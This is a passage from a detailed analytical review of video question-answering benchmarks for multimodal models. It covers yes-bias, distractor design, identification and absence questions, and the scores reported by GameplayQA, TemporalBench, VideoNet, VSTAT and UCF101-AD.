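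The gap could then almost disappear for GPT-4o and reverse for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a gap of at least 14 points would remain, so its difficulty with yes/no questions is real. Humans did slightly better on the yes/no questions even with the stricter scoring, which suggests that the questions are sound.

These scores don't show how many of the failures come from yes-bias. A model can fail on a pair of clips by answering yes twice, by answering no twice, or by answering both incorrectly when one answer should be yes and the other no. In the skiing example, PLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered yes to every question about both clips. Video-ChatGPT, which had the lowest yes/no score at 9.5 percent, answered no for both clips when asked whether skiing was the main action.

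The tendency to say yes is clearer in another part of the same benchmark, where Li and colleagues asked whether the scene changed during a video. Video-LLaVA and VILA1.5 answered yes every time, although some of the videos had no change. Always answering yes would give 50 percent accuracy on an evenly balanced set. Li and colleagues used a score based on the correlation between the models' answers and the correct ones. Both models scored 25 percent, and a perfect model would score 100.

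Even this case is ambiguous, because the prompt included a sample answer that began with "Scene change: Yes" and had placeholders for the two locations. In a published example, VILA1.5 returned the sample answer with the placeholders still in it, so it may have been copying the format instead of judging the scene. VILA1.5 also had the third-best yes/no score for actions, which it couldn't have achieved by always answering yes. Yes-bias therefore depends on the question and the prompt as well as on the model, and a bias measured with one wording may not appear with another. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of their bias is a poor guide to that of current models.

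### Where the bias might come from

One possible cause of the tendency to say yes is the model's threshold for answering yes. If nearly all of its training questions describe things that are in the video, yes is usually the correct answer. Another possible cause is low sensitivity. If the encoder produces almost the same features for skiing and for waxing a ski, the language model has little information to distinguish them and may give its usual answer.

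Li and colleagues tested a remedy for the second problem. Without retraining the models, they gave more weight to the parts of each frame that another encoder marked as important. Video-LLaVA's yes/no score for actions rose from 26.8 to 33.8 percent, while its multiple-choice score rose by less than two points. VideoLLaMA2's yes/no score did not change. Better visual features therefore help some models, but they don't seem to work for every model.

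Training a model to answer "no" more often may only shift its threshold for saying yes, which would lower the hit rate along with the false-alarm rate. Yoon and colleagues faced a similar risk when they trained models to decline questions about things that are not in the video, and measured both the gain and the loss. One of their scores is the share of unanswerable questions that a model failed to recognise as unanswerable before training but declined afterwards. Another is the share of answerable questions that it answered correctly before training but refused afterwards. Any attempt to reduce yes-bias likewise needs testing on both true and false descriptions, because a model that rejects everything would look successful on false descriptions alone.

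### GameplayQA's errors by kind of distractor

Wang and colleagues used existence questions to find out which kinds of false description models accept most often.

| Kind of distractor | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Scene (never happened) | 6.5% |
| Role (someone else did it) | 12.2% |
| Lexical (altered wording) | 14.0% |
| Temporal (happened at another time) | 35.0% |
| Cross-video (from another recording) | 39.7% |

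The right answer to all these questions is no, so the figures are false-alarm rates. A uniform yes-bias can't explain the differences between them, because a model that always says yes would accept all five kinds equally often. The temporal and cross-video distractors must be harder to reject for some other reason.

Wang and colleagues give no matching error rate for true descriptions, so the false-alarm rate alone does not show how well the models tell these distractors from true descriptions. If models accepted 90 percent of the true descriptions in comparable questions, a false-alarm rate of 35.0 percent would mean a sensitivity of about 1.67. If they accepted only 60 percent, it would be about 0.64, which is not far from guessing.

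The low rate for role distractors is surprising, because Wang and colleagues conclude elsewhere that models struggle to attribute actions to the right character. They base that conclusion mainly on accuracy across all question forms, which is 54.0 percent for other characters' actions and 62.0 percent for objects. Role distractors may be easy to reject. If a program takes "fires at the player" from an enemy's labels and asks whether the player did it, the question hardly makes sense, so a model can answer no without knowing who fired.

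### Does accepting a temporal distractor show a failure to place events in time?

Wang and colleagues take the high temporal rate as a sign that models are worse at reasoning about time than at recognising what is on screen. They may well be right, but the comparison between 35.0 and 6.5 percent supports this only if the two kinds of distractor are otherwise about equally hard, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are.

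Temporal distractors are more plausible than scene distractors. "Reloads a rifle" describes something that happens in the invented clip, and the rifle may still be in view when the explosion occurs. "Opens a crate" describes something that never happens, and the clip may not show a crate at all, so a model could reject it just by failing to find one. A fairer comparison would need scene distractors that involve objects visible at the time, such as "drops the rifle".

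Questions with temporal distractors may also be harder to understand than those with scene distractors. A temporal distractor such as "reloads a rifle" is false only if the question specifies a time or the program cuts a clip that leaves the reload out. A scene distractor needs neither, so it works in the shortest template. If a larger share of temporal distractors appear in long questions with two descriptions, part of their error rate will come from the difficulty of the wording. The published rates combine all the existence templates, so this effect can't be ruled out.

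Clip length is the third difference. GameplayQA's videos average 8 to 10 seconds in the basic recognition categories, 23 to 24 seconds in the categories that refer to a time or another label within one video, and 94.7 seconds in the category that links events across recordings. These averages also include other question forms. Wang and colleagues found that errors generally increase with video length and the number of recordings. Cross-video distractors occur only in questions about several recordings, so their 39.7 percent also reflects any difficulty added by the extra footage and any distractors that happen to be true.

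Models that received separate frames had an even more basic disadvantage, because the published prompt lists the frames in order but does not give their times. The model therefore has no timestamps to match to a question about "[00:09 to 00:10]". It could guess that the frames are one second apart, which would be right for short videos and wrong for long ones.

A set of related questions would distinguish between these explanations better. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer four questions about the invented clip.

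| Question | Right answer | Always answers yes | Recognises events but ignores the time | Recognises events and places them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the player reload a rifle? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Did the player reload a rifle between 2 and 5 seconds? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Did the player reload a rifle between 9 and 10 seconds? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Did the player open a crate between 9 and 10 seconds? | no | yes | no | no |

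Only the fourth question distinguishes a model that always answers yes from one that ignores the time. A researcher could also extract the second between 9 and 10 seconds and ask the first question about that segment alone. A model that still answers yes has either mistaken something in that second for a reload or affirmed the description without seeing one, rather than placed a reload at the wrong time.

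Wang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled frames suggests that GPT-5 mini makes some use of frame order to place events in time, even though it often accepted real events at the wrong time. When the model received the frames in random order, its accuracy fell from 67.2 to 63.1 percent on the basic recognition questions and more than twice as far, from 61.9 to 52.6 percent, on the single-video questions that involve time.

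## Identification questions and the effect of the listed options

Because an identification question lists alternatives, a model can pick the best match without a threshold for saying yes, so yes-bias doesn't lower its score. Signal detection theory predicts that models A and B, which both scored 75 percent on balanced yes/no questions, would score 71 and 66 percent on four-option questions, assuming that the evidence for each option is independent.

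Benchmarks don't all use the same names for these forms. *VGenST-Bench* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about AI-generated videos, lists "Object Existence" among its multiple-choice types. A question such as "Which object appears in the video?" is an identification question whatever a benchmark calls it, because the model compares options.

### Ruling out instead of recognising

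A model can answer an identification question correctly by ruling out the wrong options, without recognising the right one. Suppose the options for the invented clip are "opens a crate", "reloads a rifle", "throws a grenade" and "reloads a pistol". A model that cannot recognise a reload may still arrive at "reloads a rifle" by detecting that there is no crate or pistol in view and that the teammate threw the grenade.

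Ruling out options takes some perception too, but the score then reflects what the model knows about the distractors. If a model rules out each of three distractors with probability *p*, never rules out the right answer, and guesses among whatever remains, its expected score is:

```
score = (1 − p⁴) / (4 × (1 − p))
```

The score is 47 percent at *p* = 0.5 and 63 percent at *p* = 0.7, even though the model never recognises a right answer.

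Park and colleagues found evidence that models compare options in this way. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on altered versions of their questions. Adding "None of these" as an extra wrong option made little difference. Replacing the right answer with "None of these" greatly reduced every model's accuracy, because the models tended to pick the most plausible of the remaining false options. Park and colleagues conclude that models rank the options against each other and do not check each one against the video. Models may also avoid "None of these" because it is seldom right in other tests, so the drop probably has more than one cause.

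The order of the options also matters. For their main scores, Park and colleagues count a question as correct only if the model picks the right option in every rotation of the list. All the models scored higher when given each question in just one order, so some of their right answers depended on the option's position.

### Exactly one right answer

An identification question needs exactly one option that is true of the period it asks about, but when the annotations lack a label, a second option can also be true. For example, anyone who climbs a ladder also moves, but an annotator who has written "climbs a ladder" is unlikely to add "moves", so the program may offer "moves" as a distractor.

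*VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 specialised actions from 37 fields such as basketball and crochet, needed options that were similar but could not both be right. An earlier draft of the paper describes one solution, which was to remove the general term "dunk" from a list that also had the tomahawk, windmill and alley-oop dunks. Yadav and colleagues also had a language model propose actions that people might confuse with the right one, and then had a reasoning model remove any that could plausibly occur in the same clip. "Alley-oop dunk" could then appear beside "put-back dunk", in which a player catches a missed shot and dunks it.

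When the listed options are similar, a question may have no clear answer. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for the faulty questions in their GameplayQA sample.

### Why states are harder to ask about

GameplayQA's template for the player's actions asks which of the listed actions the player performed. Its template for states asks which option "best describes" the player's state. "Best" is a sensible precaution because a player can be crouching, low on ammunition and badly hurt at the same time, and each would be a fair description. But it also makes the question about how well each option fits, rather than whether it is true.

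A state can also change during a clip. If the options include both "health is low" and "health is full", each may be true of part of the invented clip. Adding "when the player was reloading" to the question removes the ambiguity.

Annotators have more to decide when they check a state than when they check an action. A reload has recognisable steps, and the annotator can point to the frame in which the magazine goes in. "Health is low" needs a cutoff, and two careful people might disagree about a health bar that is 40 percent full. A teammate's health bar may not be on screen, so the annotator has to judge from posture or an icon. A gap between models' scores on actions and states can therefore come partly from ambiguity in the questions.

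### Near-copies that point to the right answer

Builders often make distractors by altering the right answer. This keeps the options similar in subject and style, but it can make the right answer the one that all the others resemble. The table shows two sets of options for the same question, both with the right answer "player reloads a rifle".

| Every distractor alters the right answer | Two distractors alter another distractor |
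|---|---|
| player reloads a rifle | player reloads a rifle |
| player reloads a pistol | player reloads a pistol |
| player drops a rifle | player drops a pistol |
| teammate reloads a rifle | teammate reloads a pistol |

In the left-hand set, three of the four options contain "player", three contain "reloads" and three contain "rifle". Picking the most common word in each position gives the right answer without the video. In the right-hand set, the same method gives "player reloads a pistol", which is wrong.

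In *TemporalBench*, a benchmark of detailed descriptions of short videos, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on GPT-4o without showing it the videos. When every distractor was made from the right answer, GPT-4o picked the right answer 83.3 percent of the time. When two distractors were instead made from another distractor, it picked that distractor 66.4 percent of the time and the right answer only 17.7 percent. Since the right answer was the same both times, the change must come from the other options. The effect may be weaker in short templated questions, because the descriptions averaged about 42 words and gave the model far more wording to compare than a four-word label does.

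Cai and colleagues' remedy is to pair the right answer with each distractor in a separate two-option question. A question with three distractors becomes three questions, and the model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. Neither option in a pair is more central than the other. The model has to be given each pair separately, because a model given all the pairs together could pick the option that appears in every one. Random guessing earns credit 12.5 percent of the time with three distractors, compared with 25 percent on the original question.

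On TemporalBench's short videos, GPT-4o answered 75.7 percent of the individual pairs correctly, but it got every pair right in only 38.5 percent of the sets. Humans scored 89.7 and 67.9 percent. Without any video, GPT-4o still completed 26.5 percent of the sets, compared with 9.5 percent expected from guessing, so the remedy removes one clue but leaves others. Cai and colleagues had language models write the false descriptions, and the wording may still contain other traces of that process.

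GameplayQA draws its distractors from several pools, so the right answer need not be the option most similar to the others. But one distractor that closely copies the right answer can still narrow the choice. In the list "opens a crate", "reloads a rifle", "throws a grenade" and "reloads a pistol", two options differ by a single word. A test-taker who suspects that the builder made one from the other can ignore the rest and guess between those two, with an even chance of being right.

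### Options that the video rules out at a glance

Distractors can also be too different from what the video shows. If the options are "climbs a ladder", "swims across a river", "drives a truck" and "milks a cow", a model can choose the right answer from a single frame that shows a ladder, without seeing anyone climb it.

In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) measured how often models find the right option without reading the question. They tested five small open models on three video benchmarks, including STAR, and three image benchmarks. The models averaged 61.11 percent with the question and 51.57 percent without it. CLIP, an older system that scores how well a picture matches text, reached 42.1 percent by choosing the option that matched best. CLIP works on still pictures, so it does not use the order of events.

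The same result would mean little for the simplest identification questions. "Which of these actions did the player perform during the video?" can be answered by choosing the option that fits the video, so a model that ignores the question loses almost no accuracy. Ignoring the question should lower accuracy when it specifies a moment or a character. If it doesn't, the distractors probably describe things that don't appear anywhere in the video.

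Zhang and colleagues also report that this bias affects about 80 percent of questions or more. They count a question as affected if at least one of five models answers correctly without reading the question. On NExT-QA, a video benchmark with five options per question, 84.86 percent of questions meet this criterion, but about 67 percent would if the models guessed at random. All five models were right on 27.17 percent of NExT-QA's questions, which is better evidence of the bias because five independent guesses would almost never all be right.

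To make harder distractors, Zhang and colleagues had one model describe each video and another write 128 wrong answers based on the description. A program sorted these into four groups by wording and took the answer from each group that best matched the video. With these distractors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on NExT-QA fell from 79.56 to 50.36 percent. When the model wasn't shown the question, its accuracy fell from 62.31 to 25.58 percent, close to the chance level of 20 percent.

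Some of that second drop may come from distractors that are actually correct. Selecting distractors that resemble the video makes it more likely that one of them is correct by accident. Zhang and colleagues inspected options by hand but did not have people answer the new questions, so it's hard to know how many of those questions are still valid.

One MVBench task offers the right action, its opposite and "Not sure" as options. "Not sure" is never the right answer in the first hundred published questions, so a model can nearly always discard it. A model that does so can score 50 percent by guessing, rather than the 33 percent expected with three options. A model that picks "Not sure" whenever the video is unclear scores nothing on those questions.

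Some of the opposites in this task are worded so oddly that a model that can recognize unnatural English could reject them without the video. In ten of those hundred questions, the right answer uses a form of "put" and the wrong one uses a form of "divest", as in "Divesting something next to something".

### Scores for actions, states, objects and events

GameplayQA's basic recognition categories allow a rough comparison of what models perceive. The averages below cover sixteen models: three each from the GPT-5, Gemini, Qwen3 VL and Gemma 3 families, and two each from Claude 4.5 and ByteDance's Seed 1.6.

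| What the question asks about | Average of 16 models | Best model | Humans | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 70.4% | Qwen3 VL 30B, 82.0% | 75.0% | 61 |
| Objects | 69.5% | Seed 1.6, 77.1% | 100.0% | 70 |
| Actions | 64.8% | GPT-5, 79.0% | 80.0% | 162 |
| States | 58.4% | GPT-5, 70.7% | 80.0% | 147 |

The action, state and object categories mix identification questions with yes/no questions, while the only example given for events is an identification question. If all the event questions have four options, chance is 25 percent for events and higher for the other categories, so the result for events would be better than it looks. The human percentages probably rest on a handful of questions per category, so Qwen3 VL 30B's lead over people on events is weak evidence that it perceives events better than they do.

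In this table, models are worst at recognising states in a short clip, yet they do better on the player's states than on the player's actions when Wang and colleagues pool all question forms. A likely reason is that the pooled figures for actions include harder questions about how often something happened, when it happened and in what order. Models average only 36.5 percent on counting occurrences and 42.7 percent on locating times.

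The pooled gap between accuracy on world objects (62.0 percent) and on other characters' actions (54.0 percent) is only weak evidence that models struggle to tell who did what, because the questions also differ in whether they ask about an object or an action. The player's own actions are a closer comparison, and models score 2.5 points higher on those than on other characters' actions. For states, the gap between the player and other characters is 5.6 points.

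The average combines models that differ in which actions they identify better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scores 75.2 percent on the player's actions and 65.6 percent on other characters'. The weaker Qwen3 VL 8B does slightly better on other characters' actions (56.8 percent) than on the player's (53.7 percent). Perhaps working out who performed an action becomes the main obstacle only once a model is fairly good at recognising actions.

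All sixteen models date from 2025, and several have successors. The newer GPT-5.4 mini scored 90.2 percent on VGenST-Bench's simplest questions, which ask what objects are present, what they look like and where they are in the frame, even though it had to answer each question correctly in every order of the options. Humans scored 99.4 percent. Video generators made those clips from instructions to show particular objects, so the objects were probably easier to see than a crate in the corner of a shooting game.

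### Specialised actions

VideoNet tests finer distinctions between actions, such as between two figure-skating jumps. Paid online workers searched for seven clips of each action, and other workers removed the clips that didn't belong. The workers who removed clips were not experts, but five or six of the seven were usually right, so they mostly had to find the one or two that differed from the rest. Experts, or people trained for the purpose, checked 620 clips and agreed with 97.6 percent of the labels.

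Each multiple-choice question has one right action and three similar ones from the same field.

| Model or group | Accuracy with four options |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.7% |
| Non-expert humans | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 44.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44.1% |

The human score is a poor upper bound here, because a person can see every movement of a jump and still not know its name. On yes/no questions about the same actions, non-experts scored 69.1 percent with written definitions and 82.7 percent when they also had three example clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score instead fell from 72.0 to 67.2 percent when it received three examples.

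Giving the models definitions of the actions hardly helped. Yadav and colleagues infer that the models already know what the actions are but have trouble matching that knowledge to small differences in motion. Training on example clips helped more. A four-billion-parameter version of Molmo2 rose from 42.0 to 53.5 percent after training on about 162,000 labelled clips, overtaking the larger open models.

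The choice of distractors affects these results too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.1 percent on food and 58.6 percent on dance. Yadav and colleagues suggest that an air fryer in the picture is enough to identify air-frying, because few other actions involve one. Close resemblance between actions explains much of the human error but less of the models' error. When the similar actions in the yes/no version were replaced with random ones from the same field, humans with definitions improved from 69.1 to 81.5 percent, GPT-5.4 from 72.4 to 78.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 72.0 to 75.4.

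### States that a model has to track

GameplayQA's states, such as low health, are often visible in a single frame. In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "state" for something a viewer has to keep updating, such as which cup hides a ball or how many pages someone has turned. Their benchmark, VSTAT, has 1,500 questions about 834 real and computer-generated clips. Some questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a number, with partial credit for near misses. Yu and colleagues designed the questions so that no single frame or short segment contains the answer, which means that ruling out options by what is visible at the end should help very little.

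Humans scored 90.5 percent on VSTAT. They were members of the research team, though none answered questions they had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 44 percent and Gemini 3 Flash about 40, both only modestly better than always giving the most frequent answer. The open models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, did worse than that baseline.

Missed frames seem to explain little of the gap. Events in some of the generated videos lasted as little as a fifth of a second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sampled one frame per second. Yu and colleagues repeated every frame five times so that each event lasted at least a second. The model's score rose only from 51.4 to 53.6 percent, on a set where choosing the most frequent answers would score 39.2 percent.

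Yu and colleagues then replaced three simple kinds of video with written transcriptions. For a rolling die, the text gave the visible faces and the direction of each roll, and models had to count how often a certain face landed on the bottom. Leading models answered perfectly from the text, but their accuracy on video fell to about chance once the clips were longer than ten seconds. Yu and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. But the transcriptions also pick out the relevant events, so the bottleneck may include attending to the right events as well as recognising them.

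Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues compared it with the videos and found that more than half the failures began with a misrecognised event. In one cup game, someone swapped the centre and right cups, but the model recorded a swap of left and right. Other failures came from confusing people's identities, as when the model gave a volleyball player a different shirt number each time she touched the ball. Less often, the model observed an event correctly but then updated the state wrongly.

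## Absence questions and negation

An absence question lists several things and asks which one did not occur. In the usual four-option version, three options describe things that happened, and the right answer is the false description, such as "opens a crate" for the invented clip.

Wang and colleagues have absence templates for all six tracks of labels, and the program can limit a question to a time range or to the span of another label. These narrower questions are hard to generate because the window must contain three true labels of the same type. For example, the player performs only one action during the one-second explosion in the invented clip. Even questions about a whole clip require a fairly long clip. At GameplayQA's average labelling rate, a clip needs about ten seconds to include three player actions and about 42 seconds to include three actions by other characters. This may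 be one reason absence questions have the longest clips of any single-video category in the benchmark, at 38.9 seconds on average.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers also study absence by asking whether a false description is true, or by offering "none of these" when no other option is right. The table shows all three tasks for the invented clip, with the scores that signal detection theory predicts for models A and B. Both models scored 75 percent on balanced yes/no questions, but A is strongly biased toward answering yes.

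| Task | Question and options | Right answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick what did not occur | Which action did the player NOT perform? climbs a ladder; opens a crate; crouches behind a wall; reloads a rifle | opens a crate | 71% | 66% |
| Reject a false description | Did the player open a crate? | no | 60% | 75% |
| Choose "none" | Which action did the player perform? opens a crate; throws a grenade; reloads a pistol; none of these | none of these | 22% | 42% |

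To pick what did not occur, a model only has to find the option with the least evidence. Yes-bias does no harm, and the predicted scores are the same as for identification questions.

To choose "none", a model has to reject every other option, and a single false alarm makes it wrong. Model A rejects a false description 60 percent of the time, so it rejects three in a row only 22 percent of the time. (This treats the descriptions as independent and assumes that a model answers "none" only when nothing else passes its threshold.)

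Model A is better than Model B at picking what did not occur but worse at the other two tasks. A model can therefore score high on absence questions and still have a strong tendency to affirm things that never happened.

### Does a right answer show that the model checked the whole clip?

Absence questions seem to require a complete search of the video, which is much of their appeal. The argument goes like this:

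1. Exactly one of the listed actions did not occur in the clip.
2. Nobody can know that an action did not occur without checking the whole clip.
3. A model that picks the right option knows that the action did not occur.
4. So a model that picks the right option has checked the whole clip.

Because only one of the four options in an absence question is absent from the video, a model can answer by recognising the other three. In the invented clip, a viewer who has seen the player crouch, reload and start up the ladder can answer just after the seventh second, without knowing whether the player opens a crate in the last five seconds. A yes/no question does not allow this elimination, so it is reasonable to claim that answering one about absence requires checking the whole video.

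Recognising three events at different times is still a useful test, and arguably a broader one than recognising the one correct answer to an identification question. However, a model can also answer correctly by guessing. Suppose it recognises each true event with the same probability, never thinks it saw the false one, and guesses among the remaining options. By the earlier formula for ruling out options, it needs to recognise only about 78 percent of the true events to score 72 percent.

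A correct answer is also doubtful evidence that a model knows the action did not occur, because the false description may stand out from the others in the text. The three true options come from one clip and tend to fit together. For example, crouching behind a wall, reloading and climbing to a better position all fit a firefight, while opening a crate fits it less well. Wang and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 3 Flash consistently answered correctly without the video, which probably eliminated the most obvious cases.

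Models may still be able to answer some absence questions without the video. GPT-5 mini, given no video, scored 29.1 percent on the 1,383 questions in GameplayQA's temporal group, which includes the 195 absence questions. It could have scored 50 percent on the absence questions if it averaged about 26 percent on the others. A benchmark builder could reduce the problem by reusing descriptions across clips, so that "opens a crate" is the false option in one question and a true one in another.

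### Events that happened but have no label

The claim that exactly one listed action did not occur relies on complete annotation. If the player opened a crate for half a second and no one labelled it, all four listed actions occurred and the question has no right answer. An unlabelled event is less of a problem in an identification question, because it makes a second option correct but the intended answer is still true.

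GameplayQA had annotators check the false descriptions directly by confirming that each scene distractor happened nowhere in the entire video. Scene distractors are therefore safer than lexical ones when an absence question covers a whole clip.

Having someone look for the particular event is much better than treating every missing label as proof of absence, though people can still miss a brief action at the edge of the screen. This defence also doesn't cover role distractors, which the program takes from other characters' labels. If "throws a grenade" is the answer to what the player did not do, the answer key is wrong if the player threw one and annotators didn't label it. GameplayQA's question codes record the kind of distractor for existence questions but not for absence questions, so it is hard to tell how often this matters.

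Research on still images gives some idea of how often objects labelled absent are present. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled the 500 images used in the most common version of POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is in an image. Two people agreed on each new label.

| How POPE chose the absent objects | Object was present | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Common across the dataset | 2.6% | 4.4% |
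| Often seen with objects in the picture | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The original annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The error rates are low, but they rise when the objects labelled absent are ones a viewer might expect to see. Benchmark builders who want difficult false descriptions therefore have to check them more carefully. Error rates are probably higher in video benchmarks, because POPE's source annotations cover only a fixed list of 80 object types, and its still images contain no half-second events for annotators to miss.

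A false denial can test whether a model handles negation without requiring anyone to prove that something is absent. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), a study of models that judge whether statements about a video are true, includes false statements of the form "The event 'E' does not occur anywhere in the video." The event does occur, so one sighting is enough to prove the statement false. Two annotators from outside the research team checked every statement. False denials can't replace questions whose right answer is that something did not happen.

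*VERHallu* (2026), a benchmark about relations between events, pairs a question about an event with a video segment that does not contain that event. Validators confirm that the event is absent, and the answer options include a statement that the video does not give enough information to judge. The segments last only a minute or two, so it is practical to check each one in full.

### Why models do well on GameplayQA's absence questions

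In GameplayQA, the sixteen models averaged 72.0 percent on absence questions, their best result in any of the fifteen categories. They averaged 64.8 percent on recognising actions and 58.4 percent on recognising states, even though those clips were only about ten seconds long. There was reason to expect absence questions to be hard, because Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, found that GPT-3.5 and two other language models always did less well on text questions when they reasoned toward the wrong options than when they chose the right one.

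GPT-5 scored 86.2 percent on absence questions and humans scored 83.3 percent, but the human score again seems to be based on only a few questions. It is consistent with ten correct answers out of twelve, and one more correct answer would have raised it to 91.7 percent.

Easy distractors are the most likely cause of the gap between absence and recognition. When Wang and colleagues asked yes/no questions, models wrongly accepted only 6.5 percent of scene distractors, the lowest rate for any kind. Absence questions about a whole clip rely on scene distractors because annotators checked only those against the whole video, while identification questions can also use harder kinds. However, the 6.5 percent comes from existence questions, and Wang and colleagues do not report absence scores for each kind of distractor, so this explanation remains unproven.

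The comparison with states also exaggerates the gap. State recognition is the weakest of the four basic recognition categories, and some of the difficulty is in deciding which option best describes a state. That ambiguity matters less in an absence question, where three options can be roughly true as long as the fourth is plainly false. Models averaged 69.5 percent on object recognition, only 2.5 points lower than on absence questions.

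Correcting for chance would make the advantage larger, because the recognition categories for actions, states and objects include yes/no questions, which are easier to guess.

The advantage did not appear in Wang and colleagues' small test on dashcam and Lego videos, where the four models tested averaged 70.8 percent on absence questions and 75.0 percent on state questions. On the gameplay questions, the same models averaged 79.5 and 63.6 percent. The small test's scores are consistent with totals of only 18 absence questions and 15 state questions, so the reversal could be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to conclude that models are generally better at recognising what is missing than what is there.

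Harder false descriptions would help settle the matter. *VidOmni-Bench* (2026) takes them from models' mistakes. Five models wrote 2,500 detailed captions, and five people judged whether each sentence was correct. Sentences that the majority judged incorrect became the false descriptions. GameplayQA's annotators sometimes reused Gemini's mistakes in a similar way. If models still scored above 70 percent when every false option was a sentence that some model had written by mistake, easy distractors would be a much less convincing explanation.

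### When the expected action is missing

Recognizing that someone sitting at a piano is not playing it is harder than ruling out a crate that never appears. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) tests the harder case with UCF101-AD, a benchmark based on the action categories of UCF101, an established collection of action clips.

For each action, the benchmark has clips that show it and clips that do not, although the people, objects and setting in the negative clips suggest it. In some negative clips, nothing resembling the action happens. For example, a person stands near a piano. In others, people do something else in the same setting, such as dribbling and passing on a basketball court without dunking. The clips average about seven seconds. Annotators checked each negative clip for even partial versions of the action, and the team discarded about 20 percent of the candidates.

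Each question has eleven options. For a negative clip, the options are the action the scene suggests, nine unrelated actions, and the right answer, "None of the choices accurately describes this video". For a positive clip, the right answer is the action shown, and the distractors are similar actions and the same "none" option.

Abdullah and colleagues tested about twenty models. The table shows five of them and a program that always answers "none". The program's scores follow from the number of clips.

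| Model | Action absent | Action present | All clips | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 51.5% | 96.0% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.7% | 97.6% | 53.6% | 62.3% |
| Ovis2.5-9B, reasoning first | 40.4% | 96.7% | 48.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.5% | 90.1% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Valley-Eagle-7B | 11.1% | 96.4% | 24.0% | 19.9% |
| Always "none" | 100% | 0% | 84.0% | 0% |

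The test set has 3,549 negative clips and only 675 positive ones, so a program that always answers "none" gets 84 percent of all questions right, far more than any model. Abdullah and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

```
harmonic mean = 2 × absent × present / (absent + present)
```

The harmonic mean is zero if either accuracy is zero, and it falls sharply if either is low. An ordinary average would give the "none" program 50 percent, close to GPT-4o mini's 55.8. The harmonic mean still doesn't show which accuracy is low, and here it combines questions with different kinds of distractor, so the two separate accuracies are more informative.

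All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and only GPT-4o mini is proprietary, so these scores may understate what the best current models can do.

#### Why models reject "none"

A model might fail on the negative clips because it avoids the "none" option whatever the video shows. Abdullah and colleagues changed the questions in several ways that help check this. In one version, they replaced "none" with a sentence saying that the scene may suggest the action but the person is not doing it. In another, they kept "none" and replaced the suggested action with an unrelated one. They also asked a plain yes/no question about the suggested action. All scores below are for negative clips.

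| Model | Standard | Explicit denial | Suggested action removed | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 51.5% | 51.9% | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.7% | 57.6% | 98.9% | 67.1% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 34.1% | 74.7% | 93.9% | 61.1% |
| Oryx-7B | 22.1% | 58.3% | 83.2% | 79.5% |

With the suggested action removed, these models nearly always chose "none", so the suggested action misleads them, and a general bias against "none" can't be the main problem. The number of options matters little. With only four options, including the suggested action and "none", Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved slightly to 48.4 percent and VideoLLaMA3-7B fell to 43.7 percent.

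The gains from the explicit denial are harder to interpret. That option is much longer than the others and mentions the suggested action, so a model might choose it for its wording.

A model's score on one task can reveal little about its score on another. VideoLLaMA3-7B is the best of all the models at choosing "none" but the worst at answering "no" in the yes/no version. Oryx-7B is the best at answering "no", though "no" is always the right answer in that version, which favours any model that tends to say it. Abdullah and colleagues found that errors on the standard and yes/no versions tend to occur on the same clips, with an average correlation of 0.388. This means that one accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in the other, although they call the two failures tightly correlated.

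Humans correctly judged that the action was absent 86.6 percent of the time. The 36 participants answered a question like the yes/no version rather than choosing among eleven options, so their score is best compared with Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 67.1 percent on the yes/no version, not its 45.7 percent with eleven options. There is no matching human score for positive clips, so a tendency to answer "absent" could have raised the human score too.

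#### Removing the right answer from ordinary questions

*When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also replaced the right answer with a "none" option, as Park and colleagues did, using questions from two existing benchmarks, Video-MME and EgoSchema. On Video-MME, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 68.9 percent of the original questions correctly but chose "none" in only 33.9 percent of the altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on EgoSchema, with 72.0 percent on the original questions and 60.6 percent on the altered ones.

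Most of the open models did even worse on questions about time. Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none" in 17.4 percent of all altered questions but in only 2.3 percent of those that required reasoning about time. The wrong options in the time questions were closer in meaning to the missing answer, which makes them more tempting, so the difference may not reflect a specific weakness in reasoning about time.

As the number of frames rose, models answered the original questions more accurately but chose "none" less often when it was right. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about each option raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of correctly choosing "none" from 17.4 to 48.2 percent. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67.0 to 63.9 percent, and its answers grew from about 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 1,000.

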